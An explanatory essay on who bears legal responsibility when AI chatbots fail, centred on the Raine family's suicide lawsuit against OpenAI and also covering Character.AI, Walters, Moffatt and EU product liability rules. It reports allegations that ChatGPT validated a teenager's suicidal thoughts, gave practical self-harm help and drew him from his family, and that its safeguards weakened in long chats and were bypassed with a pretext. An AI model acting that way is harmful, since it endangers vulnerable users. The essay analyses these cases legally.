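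The words people use for an error may encourage one explanation over another. "Hallucination" makes a false answer sound like a temporary fault in a system that normally perceives the truth, which could make the developer seem less responsible. "Lie", the word Willison chose in 2023, suggests an intention to deceive and could make people more suspicious, but a model can produce a wrong date without any such intention. Researchers could test the effect of these words by showing people the same wrong answer, labelled either a "hallucination" or a "lie", then recording whom they blame and whether they check the next answer. Trust ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because the detailed warnings about AI text and about flattery both lowered trust without clearly changing how much people were influenced.

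## Whom does the law hold responsible when a safeguard or an answer fails?

Courts have so far given only partial answers. A Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for what its chatbot had told a customer, and an American court found OpenAI not liable for a false statement whose only reader did not believe it. In lawsuits over deaths where a user got past a safeguard or the safeguard failed on its own, judges have mostly decided only whether the cases may proceed.

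### Defects, warnings and care

In California, where most of the lawsuits over deaths are, an injured person can usually sue a maker in two ways. Under strict product liability, the maker pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the maker was careful. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm.

A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The California Supreme Court set out the second test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under it, a jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the maker has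 to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

A maker must also warn of dangers that it knew about or could have known about. A heater that tips over at a touch has a defective design. Even a well-designed heater needs a warning if covering it with a towel is dangerous. A warning doesn't automatically excuse a maker that could have removed the danger.

Makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even if its label says it is only for sitting. If the user was also at fault, the jury can divide the responsibility. If it set damages at $1 million and put 20% of the fault on the user, the maker would pay $800,000. Misuse defeats the whole claim only if it was the real cause of the harm and so unusual that the maker could not have been expected to foresee it.

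Terms of use are a contract, and a company can argue that a user who broke them has no claim. This argument is stronger in a dispute over money than in one over an injury. Since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California has treated strict liability as a duty imposed by law, which a manufacturer can't remove by contract.

### The Raines' claim

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. He later confided in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him practical information and drew him away from his family.

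The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, including features they believe fostered dependence, such as a lasting memory, a human-like manner and a tendency to agree. They also object to a change in OpenAI's rules. Under its guidelines from July 2022, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, under which ChatGPT was to let people in distress feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking care in risky situations.

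The rules quoted in the complaint are less one-sided than the lawyers' summary. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously include a teenager's remark that life feels meaningless. The 2025 version still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a flat refusal is a poor response to someone in crisis. But neither version permitted practical help with self-harm, so if the parents describe the chats correctly, ChatGPT's answers broke OpenAI's rules.

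The parents' best evidence that a safer design was feasible is that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations, alerted his parents or sent him to a person who could help. A single flag is weak evidence of danger on a service this large. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, a healthy user who sent 300 messages a day would be flagged every three or four days. Many high-confidence flags on one account are much stronger evidence, and a safeguard that reacted only to that pattern would have disturbed far fewer people than one that reacted to every flag.

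The lawyers also contrast this with requests for copyrighted material, which they say OpenAI blocked outright. That shows OpenAI could build a firm refusal, although recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than judging whether someone is in danger.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in OpenAI's own later tests when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5% in longer exchanges. The Raines' lawyers cite this weakening as a defect, yet elsewhere they call it a distraction from OpenAI's decision to drop the refusal rule. The difference matters to the case because OpenAI could plainly have kept the rule, while safety training that fades over a long conversation is closer to an inherent limit. Even so, OpenAI could have watched long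 conversations more closely or interrupted them.

The parents separately claim that OpenAI failed to warn users and families about dependence and about the weakness of its safeguards. They argue that a warning would have let them supervise their son's use or prevent it.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused the death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company said he had deliberately worked around the safety filters and repeatedly disguised his intentions.

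On causation, OpenAI pointed to his life before ChatGPT. By its account, reported in Claims Journal (2025), he told the chatbot that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years and that people around him had ignored his appeals. This history is relevant but doesn't decide the case, because under California law a defect has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause. A company that learns a user is especially vulnerable also has more reason to foresee harm.

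OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. This is its strongest factual point, because it suggests that the safeguard often worked. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that he hid his intentions, since the software must have detected some danger to respond to it. He could have hidden his intentions in some conversations and revealed them in others, but what he revealed in one was then available to OpenAI in the next. If there were about 100 referrals and each answered a different flagged message, nearly three-quarters of the 377 flagged messages received no referral.

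OpenAI's terms of use required a parent's permission for users under 18 and prohibited both bypassing safeguards and using ChatGPT for self-harm, according to an NBC report cited in IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. The version published by OpenAI (2024), effective 11 December 2024, treated using the service as agreement. But California lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel instead. The Raines also have their own claims for the loss of their son, and they were not the users who accepted the terms.

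OpenAI also cited its clause against relying on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information." That clause fits this case badly because the parents don't allege that their son died from believing a false fact, so checking ChatGPT's answers would not have protected him.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively. The company had given the court the transcripts under seal, and it added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. Until the court rules on the evidence, outsiders have two partial accounts of the conversations.

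On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI (*Order Re*, 2026). The Raines opposed this and OpenAI supported it. The order paused all 12 lawsuits until a judge took over the group, which gave OpenAI a delay it had separately requested. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

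The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December and described the basic question of whether ChatGPT is a product as still open. Swift thinks the litigation could last for years.

### Is a bypass by a distressed teenager misuse?

OpenAI will find it hard to show that such use was unforeseeable. In its February 2025 Model Spec, as quoted in the complaint, OpenAI warned that the assistant might cause harm simply by following instructions, and gave self-harm as an example. Its ban on bypassing safeguards also implies that it expected people to try. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, most of the adults who had met a refusal had tried to get around it.

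A product isn't defective just because its maker could foresee the harm. Knife makers can foresee stabbings, but they aren't liable for them, because a knife that can't cut is useless. A safeguard against self-harm is more like a fence around a swimming pool. Because the fence is meant to stop children who want to get in, its owner can't call it misuse when a child climbs it easily. The owner can still show that the fence was as high and as well built as it could reasonably be.

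It is also unclear how much Adam did to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards. When the lawsuit began, the New York Times reported that ChatGPT itself had suggested the pretext he later used. His parents' lawyers say it often gave no warning, even at the start of an exchange. If the transcripts confirm this, "bypass" is a misleading word for much of what happened. If they show weeks of careful deception after clear refusals, OpenAI has a stronger argument that its design was reasonable. Even then, a jury would have to judge his conduct by what one can expect of a 16-year-old in his condition, and any fault it found would normally reduce the damages rather than end the claim.

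The argument about misuse is stronger when the user is an adult, because a jury may expect adults to do more to protect themselves. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a parallel lawsuit over Zane Shamblin, who was 23. The argument is stronger still when the user sets out to hurt someone else. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The gunman's misuse can't count as the victim's own fault, however, so OpenAI has to argue instead that it owed the victim no duty or that the gunman's crime was the real cause.

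In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge ruled only that the overlap with a state lawsuit was no reason to wait, and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

### Is a chatbot a product?

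Strict liability applies to products, while service providers are normally liable only for negligence. The most important decision so far on whether chatbots are products or services came from a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used the app heavily.

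Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about particular design features (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The company also argued that users have a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech.

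The ruling helps the Raines, but a California court doesn't have to follow it. It also came before any trial, when a judge assumes the allegations are true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so that case will not produce a verdict or a ruling on appeal.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service" in the coordinated cases. In social media cases, the National Law Review cites a California judge who found Facebook more like a service, and a federal judge who asked whether each disputed function resembled a product rather than classifying whole platforms. The federal judge's method suits chatbots better. An age check or an alarm for repeated mentions of suicide works the same way for every user and is part of the design, but a particular sentence in an answer is harder to separate from the ideas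 it expresses.

If OpenAI wins on this point, the families lose their strict liability claims but can still argue that the company was negligent. They would then have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care, and the 377 flagged messages would probably matter just as much.

Chatbot makers may also invoke Section 230, an American law that protects online services from claims over content that other people provide. The law fits a forum that hosts a stranger's post much better than a chatbot that writes the answer itself.

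### Who answers for a false answer?

In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It replied that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit, and he sued OpenAI for defamation in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The warnings were a large part of the reason OpenAI won. ChatGPT had told the journalist that it could not open the document, and OpenAI's notices said that answers might be wrong. The journalist soon established that the accusation against Walters was false and never published it. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no damages he could recover. Each of these grounds was enough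 for OpenAI to win, so the case doesn't establish that a disclaimer would protect OpenAI if a reader believed a false accusation and passed it on to the victim's employer.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read the correct rule on a page linked in the answer. It also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

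The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to think one part was less reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

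The two results are consistent. Moffatt believed the answer, bought tickets because of it and lost money, whereas the journalist in *Walters* did not believe the chatbot's answer for long. Air Canada also sets its own fares and could have checked every answer its chatbot gave about them, but OpenAI can't know the facts about everyone whom users might mention. The advice to check therefore carries more weight when it comes from a general chatbot than from a company describing its own rules, because customers have no better source for those rules than the company itself.

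Warnings have been less useful in Germany. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. Campact wanted the claim stopped and did not seek damages. Such a case is easier to win because the claimant does not have to show that the company was careless.

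None of these decisions covers a user who believes a general chatbot's medical advice and is harmed, but courts will soon have to consider such cases. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT delayed treatment until a massive blood clot reached the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents are suing over the death of their daughter, who died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They argue that designing the schedule amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

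Older cases about books and newspapers favour OpenAI here. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. An American appeal court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave a horseradish remedy on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes.

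Courts might treat a chatbot differently from a book because it answers one person's question, often after that person has described their symptoms, and because its developer can change how it answers everyone. The court in *Winter* also suggested that software which fails to do what it was designed for might count as a product. Lawyers for injured users will therefore probably attack a chatbot's design instead of one false sentence. For example, they could argue that ChatGPT should not plan changes to medication without involving a doctor.

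*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. A state can enforce its consumer law without showing that a particular user's chat caused a death, so arguments about what a particular teenager did may help OpenAI less in these cases.

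### What a maker may plead

Legislators have begun to limit the available defences. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument would therefore fail in California. A company can still dispute causation, deny that the harm was foreseeable or argue that the user was partly at fault. OpenAI's answer to the Raines relied on those defences, and AB 316 would do little to weaken them even if it applied to a death in 2025.

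The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas Californian courts are still dealing with disputes over whether it is one. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also covers older products that are substantially changed after that date, and an update can be a substantial change.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. The explanatory part of the directive counts misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances as foreseeable use, mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children, and states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A family in the Raines' position would have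 a considerably easier argument under these rules than in California.

| A maker's argument | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepted terms that limit liability | Weak against claims for injury, especially a minor's | Not allowed |
| The user was partly at fault | Normally reduces the damages | Can reduce or remove liability |
| The maker gave a warning | Helps against a claim of failure to warn, but doesn't settle a claim about design | Not enough if the product is otherwise defective |
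| The AI acted autonomously | Not allowed since January 2026 | Not among the listed defences |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Relevant to warnings and negligence | A defence, unless the country has removed it |

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover damage to a reputation or overpayment for a ticket, so it would not have helped Walters or Moffatt. It also doesn't count information as a product. European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose is information, like the newspaper's horseradish remedy, or a software malfunction.

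### "No model can avoid this"

Developers often say that no model can be completely free of jailbreaks or false answers. This kind of argument worked in *Walters*. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations against people. The judge replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was, and that Walters had to prove actual fault.

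In product liability, the argument is weaker. The European defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, and developers already warn users under the text box that their chatbots can make mistakes. In 1995, Germany's highest civil court rejected the defence in a case where an exploding bottle of mineral water hurt a child. The producer could not detect every hairline crack, but the danger of such cracks was well known. A developer that knows its chatbot will sometimes give a dangerous answer is in much the same position, even if it can't predict which answer that will be.

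American law has a doctrine for products that nobody can make entirely safe. The usual example is the early rabies vaccine, which could have terrible side effects but prevented a disease that was almost always fatal. Such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly, gives adequate warnings and sells it for a use whose benefits justify the risk. Courts have applied this doctrine mainly to drugs, but its logic suits chatbots because it makes liability depend on the use. A chatbot that is wrong one time in 20 may be well worth having for homework, but that error rate could be indefensible in one that tells epileptics how to reduce their medication.

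Developers can also argue that nobody can propose a safer design for a system that nobody fully understands. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that when a generative AI system makes a mistake, its makers have no precise idea why. But an injured person doesn't have to explain why a model chose each word. A safer design can be a change around the model, such as an age check, a person who reviews repeated warnings, or a block on one kind of request. Under the European directive, opacity can even help the injured person, because a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and it is at least likely.

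A developer that defends itself by saying a failure is an inherent limit of chatbots also admits that it knew of the danger. That defense answers someone who expected a chatbot never to fail, but it does little to explain why the company offered the chatbot for a use in which a known failure could kill, or offered it to children without anything to catch that failure. Withdrawing chatbots from every dangerous subject would also do harm, because some people who ask about medication or suicidal thoughts have nobody else to ask. The law allows for this when it compares risks and benefits, but the developer must show that the benefit was real and that no reasonable precaution would have preserved it at less risk. In the Raines' case, a precaution could have started with the messages that OpenAI's software had already flagged.
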